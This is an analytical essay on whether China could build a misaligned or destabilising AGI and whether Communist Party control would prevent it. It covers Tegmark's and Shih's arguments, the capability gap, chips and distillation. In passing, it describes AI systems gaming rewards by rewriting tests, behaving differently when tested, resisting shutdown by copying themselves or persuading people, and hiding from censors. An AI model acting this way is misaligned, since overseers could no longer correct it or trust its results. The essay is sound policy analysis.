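# Could China build a misaligned or destabilising AGI, and would state control prevent it?

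## What a misaligned or destabilising AGI is, and who would build it in China

Some people argue that China is unlikely to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that escapes human control, because the Chinese Communist Party puts its own hold on power first and can stop any company in the country. Others reply that the Party can control a company without knowing what its AI will do, that secrecy hides danger, or that a race with the United States would lead China to set caution aside.

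### AGI, misalignment and loss of control

An AGI is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human. Definitions vary a little. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), for example, requires an AGI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. People tend to discuss the two together because an AGI could do AI research, including research on its own successor, so superintelligence might soon follow.

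Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have come down fast since then. Many people now expect AGI within ten years, and a few think it is already here.

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend, whether or not the developers' own goals are good. If a Chinese company trains its chatbot to repeat the Party's position on Taiwan, and the chatbot does so, it is aligned with its developers, even if people in Taiwan object to the answer.

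Misalignment can come from ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a central method, developers score what a system does and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what they want. Suppose a company rewards a coding model each time a program passes its automatic tests. The model can earn the full reward by repairing the program, or by rewriting the tests so that anything passes and leaving the program broken. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the sorcerer's apprentice, but note that an AI might fully understand what its makers meant and still pursue the target they set. They point to recent cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to get a reward.

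Developers can learn from a good score what a system did, but very little about why. A model with the goals its trainers wanted can behave in training exactly like a model with some other goal, and the difference may show only later, in a situation the training never covered. Testing is of limited help because the most capable models can often detect a test and sometimes behave differently during it.

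Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Chinese documents call it *shikong* (失控). China's leader, Xi Jinping, used the word about AI in a speech at the 2026 World AI Conference, and DigiChina's *Forum* says this was his first known use of it in that sense. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control. The coding model that rewrites its tests is a nuisance if an engineer notices and retrains it. Loss of control happens only if the system is capable enough to get round the people who would correct it, or if people have stopped checking.

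Rendall and colleagues think it is a fallacy to assume that people could simply switch off a superintelligence. Almost any goal is harder for a system to reach once it is off, so a superintelligence would have a reason to prevent shutdown. It might do so by copying itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it running. How likely this is remains uncertain. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* replies that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. That answers the objection that the danger is too vague to take seriously, but it does not show how likely the danger is. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large risk to human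 existence or that they pose none, which seems a reasonable starting point.

### Three different dangers

Arguments about a Chinese AGI often slide between three outcomes that have little in common except that they are bad.

One kind of misaligned or destabilising AGI obeys nobody. It could do harm without being hostile. Stephen Hawking compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill in the valley. Similarly, an AGI with the wrong goal might take electricity, land or computers that people need, because its task uses them and its goal gives it no reason not to take them.

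Another kind of destabilising AGI is one that obeys the Party, which then uses it to dominate. At home, that could mean surveillance and coercion on a scale that no police force could staff. Abroad, it could mean military or economic pressure that other countries cannot resist. An engineer would consider such a system a success because it does what its owners want. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely for the lead, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable but add that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States.

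The remaining danger is a crisis that begins before the AGI exists. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive and lasting advantage may attack while it still can, and states have started preventive wars for that reason. But politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless. An attack becomes more plausible if one side can see that the other's AI is rapidly improving itself.

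An AGI, or any lesser AI, is destabilising if it raises the chance of war, crisis or a breakdown of order, and it can do this even when its operators fully control it. For example, China might build a system that finds American missile submarines at sea, but only when its commanders ask it to. The United States relies on those submarines to strike back after a nuclear attack, so American planners would have to wonder whether they still could, and in a crisis they might fire sooner. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such a system, even one run by a superintelligence. He may be right, but American planners could still fear that the system works and act on that fear.

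The claim that the Party would keep an AGI under its control applies directly to only one of these outcomes, the AGI that obeys nobody. Party control would not protect against domination, which requires an AGI that the Party controls. It would also do little to reassure a rival government, which might be more alarmed by a Chinese AGI that works than by one that does not. A person can therefore accept the party-control argument and still think a Chinese AGI very dangerous. The dangers can also reinforce each other, because a government that fears domination by its rival has a motive to hurry, and hurrying could produce a system that nobody can correct.

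### Two meanings of "limits"

People on both sides of the dispute say that state control limits Chinese AI companies. Some mean that officials keep the companies from acting recklessly, for example by blocking the release of a model that would help attackers break into a power grid. Others mean that officials make the companies slower and weaker by adding paperwork, censoring training data or frightening investors. State control can have both effects, but a single rule can have just one of them.

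China's testing rules for AI models can slow a company without making its models safer. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party body that regulates online content and public AI services, requires developers to register their models and test them before release. The China analyst Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the CAC's main concern for most of the past five years was "content security", meaning that AI should not upset the existing controls on what people read online. A test for content security takes developers time and would catch a chatbot that criticises the Party, but there is no reason to expect it to catch a coding model that cheats. Over roughly the last two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have begun to cover other risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control, so their oversight probably does more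 to make models safer than it used to.

China's leaders have had to weigh these two effects against each other. They cracked down on technology companies between 2020 and 2022. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and according to Sheehan, the gap between American and Chinese AI alarmed them enough that they reconsidered how to balance control and development. Some of the weakness comes instead from American export controls, which restrict the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes an industry that is adapting to the chip shortage but is still constrained by it.

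A company that is slow may still reach AGI later, and if it has skimped on safety work to catch up, the delay will not have made the result any safer. Evidence that Chinese companies are behind does not show that officials have stopped any of them from taking a dangerous step.

### The companies

Commercial companies build most of China's best-known models, though the state has done much to create the conditions for them. The 2017 national AI plan mobilised ministries, research institutes, local governments and private companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and private and venture investors put in substantial money alongside the state.

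DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Hardly anyone outside the field had heard of it before early 2025. Its sudden fame then wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). In July 2026, DeepSeek upgraded its V4-Flash model for work as an agent, which means carrying out multi-step tasks by itself (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*).

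Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. The latest, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Yan, 2026) reports that Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026. This makes K3 an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

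Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing. It makes the GLM models and has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026.

Alibaba, the online retail and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models and has far more money than the start-ups. Alibaba and Tencent, another technology giant, together made about 120 billion yuan of capital investment in AI in a single quarter, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has one of the strongest video generators in the world, Seedance, and Huxiu reports that ByteDance's leaders want to scale up to models with five to ten trillion parameters.

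Huawei, which makes telephone networks, also has its own models, but it matters more here as a designer of AI chips that Chinese developers can use instead of those from the American company Nvidia. The food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese hardware, which shows that frontier-scale work on domestic chips is possible.

Gul counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens in China that produce competitive models. He regards the number as a national strength, because China would stay competitive even if one or two of them failed badly. But it also makes a dangerous AGI harder to prevent, because officials would have to monitor all of the companies, including those whose main business is food delivery. The count doesn't show whether any of them is seriously trying to build AGI, and Gul thinks China is more concerned with practical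 uses.

### The authorities

China's government and Party have overlapping bodies, but the Party holds power. It works through direct lines of command and through Party committees inside state organisations. Xi and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee are at the top, and Party commissions below them set the direction for each field. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, chairs the one for science and technology.

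The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces most of China's binding rules on AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. This helps explain why the agency began by regulating content.

The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, takes part in AI testing that concerns cyber vulnerabilities. A separate police ministry enforces network security inside the country.

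Three other bodies deal mainly with economic and technical development. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, began coordinating AI policy across the government some time after ChatGPT appeared, although Beijing never announced this and Sheehan is unsure how well the coordination works. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes AI in industry, co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going and pays for large national projects.

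Local governments carry out national plans and test their own policies. The science and technology commission then spreads some of these policies to the rest of the country. The army has its own small units in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen that look for commercial breakthroughs and put the companies behind them in touch with military users.

None of these bodies both specialises in judging the dangers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and has authority over everyone involved. The technical institutes that can assess a model may lack the standing to decide what counts as a threat to national security, and the leaders who could quickly halt a company depend on others to tell them when they should. Asia Society finds much the same gap in Washington, where the officials who know most about testing models cannot stop a release.

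## The argument that the Communist Party would not permit an AGI it cannot control

The best-known version of this argument comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against racing to build AGI. In an interview for CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), Tegmark said that the United States does not need to talk China out of building AGI. He said the Chinese government wants to stay in control, which would give it a reason to hold back even if the United States did not exist.

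Tegmark thinks that people are much closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024), he told an audience in Lisbon that whoever builds it first will therefore lose control to it. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because the winner loses too, so a ruling party that wants to keep power gains nothing by winning. He hopes that the US and Chinese governments will each impose safety standards on their own companies, purely to protect themselves. The two could then press everyone else, including North Korea, to join a moratorium.

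### Musk's warning in Beijing

Tegmark supports this with a story he heard from Elon Musk. As Tegmark tells it, Musk told senior Chinese officials at a meeting in early 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would rule the country in the Party's place. Some of the officials had never thought about this, and they reacted strongly. Less than a month later, China released its first AI regulations.

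Press reports support part of the story. Musk was in China from 30 May to 1 June 2023. AFP's *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI* (2023) quotes him saying a few days later that he had warned the leadership of a risk to the government's sovereignty, and that he thought "they took that concern to heart". *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’* (Butts, 2023) reports that he gave much the same account in July. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) reports that he met at least three high-level officials in 44 hours. It also cites a Reuters report that he saw Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology, though neither Musk nor the government made that meeting public.

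There is only Musk's word for how strongly the officials reacted. CNBC asked China's foreign ministry and Tesla about the story and reported no confirmation from either. MIT Technology Review's account of the trip, based on official statements and social media, covers supply chains and Tesla's Shanghai factory but no talk of AI. Musk also had reason to think well of his hosts, since that factory had made more than half of the cars Tesla sold worldwide the year before.

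The dates count against the claim that Musk's warning produced the regulations. The CAC, the internet regulator, published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, seven weeks before Musk arrived. Sun and Zeng note in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that public comment closed on 10 May. The final version came out in July, six weeks after he left. A meeting in "early 2023" could have come before the draft, but Musk himself places it on the May trip.

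China had made binding AI rules before these. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, describes rules from 2021 and 2022 on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, and on deepfakes and other synthetic media. Both grew out of the Party's long-standing worries about online content. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies had the most influence on the rules, and Sheehan finds that Xi and the other top leaders were not the key players. That makes it even less likely that one alarming conversation at the top started the process.

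Musk's own first account was more modest than Tegmark's. He said he had learned from the officials that China would start regulating AI. They may have been describing a plan already under way, a connection AFP made at the time.

The draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), forbade "subversion of state power" only in the content that a model generates. They required companies to submit a security assessment before offering a product to the public. If a model produced forbidden content, the company had three months to retrain it so that it would not do so again. None of the 21 articles covers an AI system that its operators cannot stop. The anecdote is fair evidence that some senior officials heard the argument in 2023, but very weak evidence that they acted on it.

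### Shih's brakes

Unlike Tegmark, Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies the Chinese elite, expects the Party to invest heavily in AI while also developing brakes for it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel this in May 2025, in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, drawing partly on a speech by Ding at Davos. In the United States, by contrast, he thinks all but one or two companies are just investing as much as they can to reach AGI soon.

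Shih expects the Party to place people in government agencies and in companies that use AI, with the job of slowing or stopping the technology if necessary. He is "all but certain" that a person or team at DeepSeek's headquarters can already "pull the plug". He has not seen such a team there, but infers that it exists because, he says, every major Chinese internet company has one.

Asked why the government kept up its zero-COVID policy for so long, Shih said that the Party's instinct to preserve its power repeatedly leads to bad policy. He said it will accept slower growth, and even deaths, to avoid losing control over banks or scientists. If he is right, having to delay an AI model would hardly deter the Party.

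Shih's interview changed the mind of one essayist, writing online in June 2026, who had assumed that American companies must win because the Party is repressive. The essayist concluded that if the danger is a superintelligence that escapes control, the more obsessed with power one thinks the Party is, the more one can trust it. Such a regime would see a data centre full of artificial geniuses as a kind of invasion. Its motive might be deplorable, but could still protect everyone else. The essayist applied this argument only to a world in which a rogue superintelligence is much more likely than an obedient one, and ended up ambivalent about who should win.

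### The five premises

None of these versions is set out as a formal argument. To get from the Party's love of power to the conclusion that China will not build an AGI that escapes control, one needs something like this:

1. China's leaders rank keeping power above winning in AI.
2. They see that an AGI nobody can control would threaten their power.
3. They can see what the companies are doing and halt it.
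4. This would work in time against a misaligned model.
5. Foreign competition would not make them accept the risk.

The argument needs every one of its premises. Leaders who cared most about winning might knowingly run the risk. Leaders who cared most about power, but expected an AGI to obey them, would have a strong reason to build one. If a company could train a model without officials noticing, the leaders' wishes would make no difference. Officials with the authority to stop any company might not use it if a misaligned model looked fine to them. And leaders who understood the danger might go ahead because they were more afraid of an American AGI.

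An argument with five plausible premises can still be fairly weak. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five are true at only about 33 per cent. The premises probably aren't independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. Even if a premise is false, it doesn't follow that China will build a misaligned AGI. Its companies might never build AGI at all, or their engineers might work out how to align it.

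Tegmark relies mostly on the first two premises, and he needs a strong form of the second, in which leaders believe that AGI is uncontrollable and not just risky. If they believe that, the fifth premise follows almost automatically, because nobody who wants power would race to build something that would take it away. But suppose a leader thinks there is a one in ten chance of losing control of a Chinese AGI, and a one in two chance that an American AGI would bring down the Party. A leader who cared only about power might then build the AGI. Tegmark's remark that China would hold back even if the United States didn't exist does not address this case, because here the reason to build is the threat from an American AGI.

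He needs the fourth premise less than Shih does. If officials forbade AGI, they would not have to work out whether a particular model was misaligned, though they would still have to recognise a project that was about to produce AGI. Shih expects China to build the technology, so safety would depend on officials seeing trouble coming and stopping it. Shih describes the brakes that the Party wants but does not show that they would work on a misaligned AGI. He also gives some reason to doubt the fifth premise, since he says that Xi regards competition with the United States as very important and "wants to win".

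The essayist is confident about the Party's motive but much less confident about the fourth premise. An official who noticed a problem might keep quiet for fear of being called a troublemaker, and a sufficiently capable AI might be impossible to stop anyway.

The first premise may also be truer at some times than at others. The Carnegie Endowment identifies technological confidence and economic growth as the main influences on Chinese AI policy since 2017, so how much leaders will give up for control could change with both.

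### A love of power can also be a reason to build

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its AI out of fear for Party rule. People made similar predictions about the internet, she said, and all of them proved false. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what the technology may do at home.

Tegmark could reply that the internet is a bad comparison because an AGI, unlike a network, might have goals of its own. That seems right about the technology, but Schaefer is predicting what leaders will do, and leaders who succeeded in controlling the internet may well expect to control an AGI too. If they are wrong, they will find out only after they have built it.

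Tegmark describes the same temptation in the United States. In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, replied that the real motive was a "false hope" that AGI would give its creator power. I see no reason in his argument why the Party would not share that hope.

This is a serious problem for the essayist's conclusion, because an obsession with power makes the Party more trustworthy only if its leaders already believe they could not control an AGI. If they believe they could, the same obsession makes them more dangerous.

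### Does the argument prove too much?

The first two premises apply to other governments as well as China's. Musk said in July 2023 that no government wants a digital superintelligence to unseat it. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Yicai Global in Shanghai in 2025 that all countries want to prevent AI from taking over (*'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). Tegmark accepts this, so he expects both the US and Chinese governments to restrain their own companies.

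Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has applied similar reasoning to American companies. In a debate with Tegmark published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball said he suspected that OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors would not release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government. Tegmark wants the law to make companies demonstrate in advance that their models will not do this. He evidently does not think the companies' own interest in avoiding it is enough.

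Tegmark must think that governments can want to stay in charge and still fail to prevent an uncontrollable AGI, because if that motive were enough, there would be no suicide race for him to warn about. For example, the members of the American commission presumably did not want a machine to replace the US government, but they recommended a race because they thought AGI would be controllable.

The argument could still support trusting China in particular, but only if it relies on something China has more of than the United States. The obvious candidate is the Party's hold over companies, so the argument depends mostly on its third and fourth premises.

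### Wanting to avoid a danger and recognising it

A strong wish to prevent a misaligned AGI might lead the Party to fund testing and hire good engineers, but it would not enable the Party to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests is aligned. Nobody has a reliable method for that yet, in China or anywhere else. Similarly, rulers who fear a coup spend money on informers and guards, but some are still overthrown by people they trusted because they could not tell who was lying.

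Shih says that experts have many channels to the top leadership, and he thinks Xi is probably better prepared than American leaders. But he says Xi now makes many decisions in small groups whose other members mostly rank below him, and that nobody in them would dare to disagree. If Xi decided that a model was safe, an official with doubts would have little chance of changing his mind.

### What would make someone pull the plug

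When Patel asked what would make the people at DeepSeek shut their system down, Shih gave the example of AI-generated content about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. If such content spread faster than censors could control it, he said, they would have to stop the system from producing more. He also said the Party fears that someone inside or outside its ranks could use AI to take its power. He mentioned an AGI "taking off" too, but as a result of a hostile person's actions.

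Tegmark is worried about an AI that nobody is directing, which is a different problem from banned content or a person using AI to seize power. Banned content is easy to notice because it does its damage by being seen, and officials can remove it after it appears. A misaligned AGI might write acceptable answers about Falun Gong while copying itself to other computers. If it understood what would get it shut down, it would have a reason to avoid banned topics.

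In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasts Chinese law's focus on information control and data protection with a new California law that requires companies to plan for an AI that could exceed human control. The Cyberspace Administration of China's recent attention to loss of control may be narrowing this gap.

The brakes Shih describes could still help against the danger Tegmark describes, because a team with the authority and practice to shut down a service within minutes would be useful whatever the reason for the shutdown. But someone would have to tell the team to act, and a censor watching for banned content would probably have nothing to report.

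## Whether Chinese companies can build AGI and are trying to

The Party's control over AGI matters only if someone in China could build it. No test can settle that in advance, so the best available evidence is how far Chinese models are behind American ones and why.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier of AI since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On Epoch's general index of capability, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap used to be wider. In mid-2024, the researcher Sihao Huang told the 80,000 Hours podcast that China was a year and a half to two years behind. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch's index.

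Newspapers often report the gap between Chinese and American AI as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who put it at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October. Stanford University's annual AI Index had already put it at 2.7 per cent in April (Caixin Global, 2026). Scores bunch together near the top of a test. If one model gets 97 per cent of the questions right and another gets 94, the second is only about 3 per cent behind, but it makes twice as many mistakes. Its developers might need months to eliminate the extra ones.

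Estimates of how many months Chinese models are behind also depend on the choice of tests. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it was about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Agent work and short programming tasks make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is especially good at programming. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty as well as each model's ability, so a model gains little by doing well on easy tests. K3 did worse at hard mathematics, where it scored below a seven-month-old American model. The Epoch figure is probably the better guide to progress towards AGI, because an AGI would have to be good at most intellectual work.

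Governments have looked most closely at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, in July 2026, the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks but nearly seven on the networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

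AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the best American models. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average. On a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

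Moonshot made up much of this ground within three months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new and better-defended networks. Neither model could complete the hardest one. On this measure, the lag was about four months when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro and five when it published the weights in November. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July, while the models that anyone can download have become better at hacking.

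All of these figures compare announced models, so they may understate the American lead. scaling01 points out that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that his company does not release a weaker model and keep a stronger one for itself, according to 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026). If those two companies are typical, the true gap is at least several weeks longer than the public one.

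### Chips, money and people

Computing power is the main thing holding Chinese companies back. The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. American export controls are a large part of the reason. With fewer chips, a company can still make one very good model, but it can test fewer ideas beforehand and run fewer copies afterwards. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models but not America's total computing power. With AGI, the difference could be very large, since a country that can run a million copies of an AI researcher should progress faster than one that can run 50,000.

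Liang spoke privately to investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked two months later. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he said that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was chasing the Americans with a twentieth of their resources. He put the lag at 12 to 18 months, longer than any of the recent outside estimates, and wanted to cut it to six months or even three. Because he was raising money, Liang had a reason to stress the shortage, but also a reason to make DeepSeek look close to the front.

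Liang reportedly told the investors that four of Huawei's AI chips do the work of one from Nvidia. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds this about right for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Much of that work is moving data through memory, which Huawei's chips do fairly well. Training takes far more arithmetic, and thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, so one slow or broken machine can delay all the others. Cunningham estimates that replacing one of Nvidia's best chips for frontier training takes eight to ten of Huawei's.

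He estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips could complete the main training run for a model like K3 in about 49 days, and the same number of Nvidia chips in about five. A company willing to wait can therefore train such a model without Nvidia. But the main run may take only a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model, because engineers also test designs and train smaller versions first. If each experiment takes several times as long, the company learns more slowly. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips alone, but the model performs below the leading ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for the most important training.

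The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and full of bugs, according to Epoch AI, which expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Huawei cannot easily make up for weaker chips by producing more of them, because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China's whole supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

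Chinese companies do have large numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly four times what Liang said DeepSeek had. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers have brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. A change in American policy could matter more than either. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. This assumes that China would take the chips, but Beijing has discouraged some purchases from Nvidia.

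Chinese companies partly compensate with efficient designs. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters to process each token, or fragment of text. Cunningham estimates that the main training run took about a quarter of the computing that would have met the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order. His figure is rough because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained K3 on.

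Chinese AI companies also have less funding than American ones. Stanford's AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Moonshot, one of the best-funded Chinese start-ups, raised $3.5 billion in its latest round.

A shortage of talent seems to be a smaller problem. Liang told his investors that China lacks resources, not talent. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) quotes a 2024 interview in which Liang said that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had come back from overseas. Many were new graduates or doctoral students. He conceded that the top 50 people in the field might not be in China, but thought that DeepSeek could train such people itself.

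### Distillation

Chinese companies may also be learning from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a company could give Anthropic's Claude a million programming problems and train its own model to imitate the answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using the outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls cover.

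Anthropic has said several times that it traced distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories. It is hard to tell how much the laboratories gained. Fable had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so Fable's outputs could have improved the late stages of K3's training but could hardly account for the whole model. Older American models could have contributed more.

The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why K3 was good at programming but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced help with attacks, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of such help. This is plausible, but K3.1 Pro's results show the weakness didn't last. Moonshot found some way to teach the missing skills, whether or not it had copied K3's other skills from Claude.

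Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, and scaling01 lists distillation as one possible reason. Catching up is also easier than leading, because the leaders have already shown what works. Companies can also train specifically for well-known public tests.

Distillation is much more useful for following than for leading, because it needs a stronger model to copy. If American companies built an AGI and kept it to themselves, Chinese companies would have no answers to copy and might fall further behind. If the American companies sold access to it, Chinese companies could use its answers as some of the training material for their own AGI.

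### What the companies say they want

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a Chinese company trying to build AGI. In the leaked talk, Liang called AGI its only main line of work. He described progress as a series of steps. The step for 2025 was reasoning in writing before answering, and the step for 2026 is agents. The next is continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job as an employee does. According to elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), he then expects a "gradual singularity", in which models can do everything people can, including developing better models, followed by robots as the last step.

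Liang also said that DeepSeek builds its models first of all for its own developers to use, because this is the fastest way to AGI. The company therefore plans to have its AI help improve its own successors, a process central to many accounts of how people could lose control of AI.

The transcript is probably genuine. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed it. But speech-recognition software produced the transcript and an AI edited it, so individual words and numbers may be wrong. Yao, who wrote about Liang's interviews, could find no public recording and no confirmation from DeepSeek.

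Liang's talk of AGI seems to be more than a sales pitch, though founders who need money often make enormous promises. He told investors that a full turn to commercial business was very far off, and that discussing product lines at any time in the previous three years would have been a waste of time. He has also given up whole markets, including video generation, because he does not think they lead to AGI. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, likewise describes a founder pursuing an ultimate goal rather than short-term gains. Liang was already saying in 2024, before DeepSeek was famous, that its goal was AGI.

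Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told its cloud computing conference in September 2025 that AGI would be only the beginning and that the final goal was a superintelligence that improves itself. Zhipu and Moonshot also describe AGI as their aim. These statements are weaker evidence of intent than DeepSeek's choices. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing and would profit from enthusiasm about AI even if AGI never came.

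Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, gave a different impression in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* in 2025. He described a Chinese AI community that cares less than the American one about when AGI will arrive or whether AI will improve itself, and more about practical applications. That may well be true of most people in the industry, but it would take only one or two companies like DeepSeek to build an AGI.

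### What the leadership wants

State plans emphasise using AI much more than building AGI. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. It targets over 70 per cent penetration for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and over 90 per cent by 2030. Companies could meet these targets with products far less capable than AGI.

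Specialists disagree about whether such plans show what the leaders believe. In a forum that DigiChina published after Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China thinks it can win by adopting AI widely and is not racing to AGI. She noted that the government had improved access to data and computing across the country instead of giving key resources to a few companies pursuing AGI. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University, noted that the official account of the session did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. The expert who spoke to the Politburo was an older researcher in computer vision, which was not the fastest-moving area of AI.

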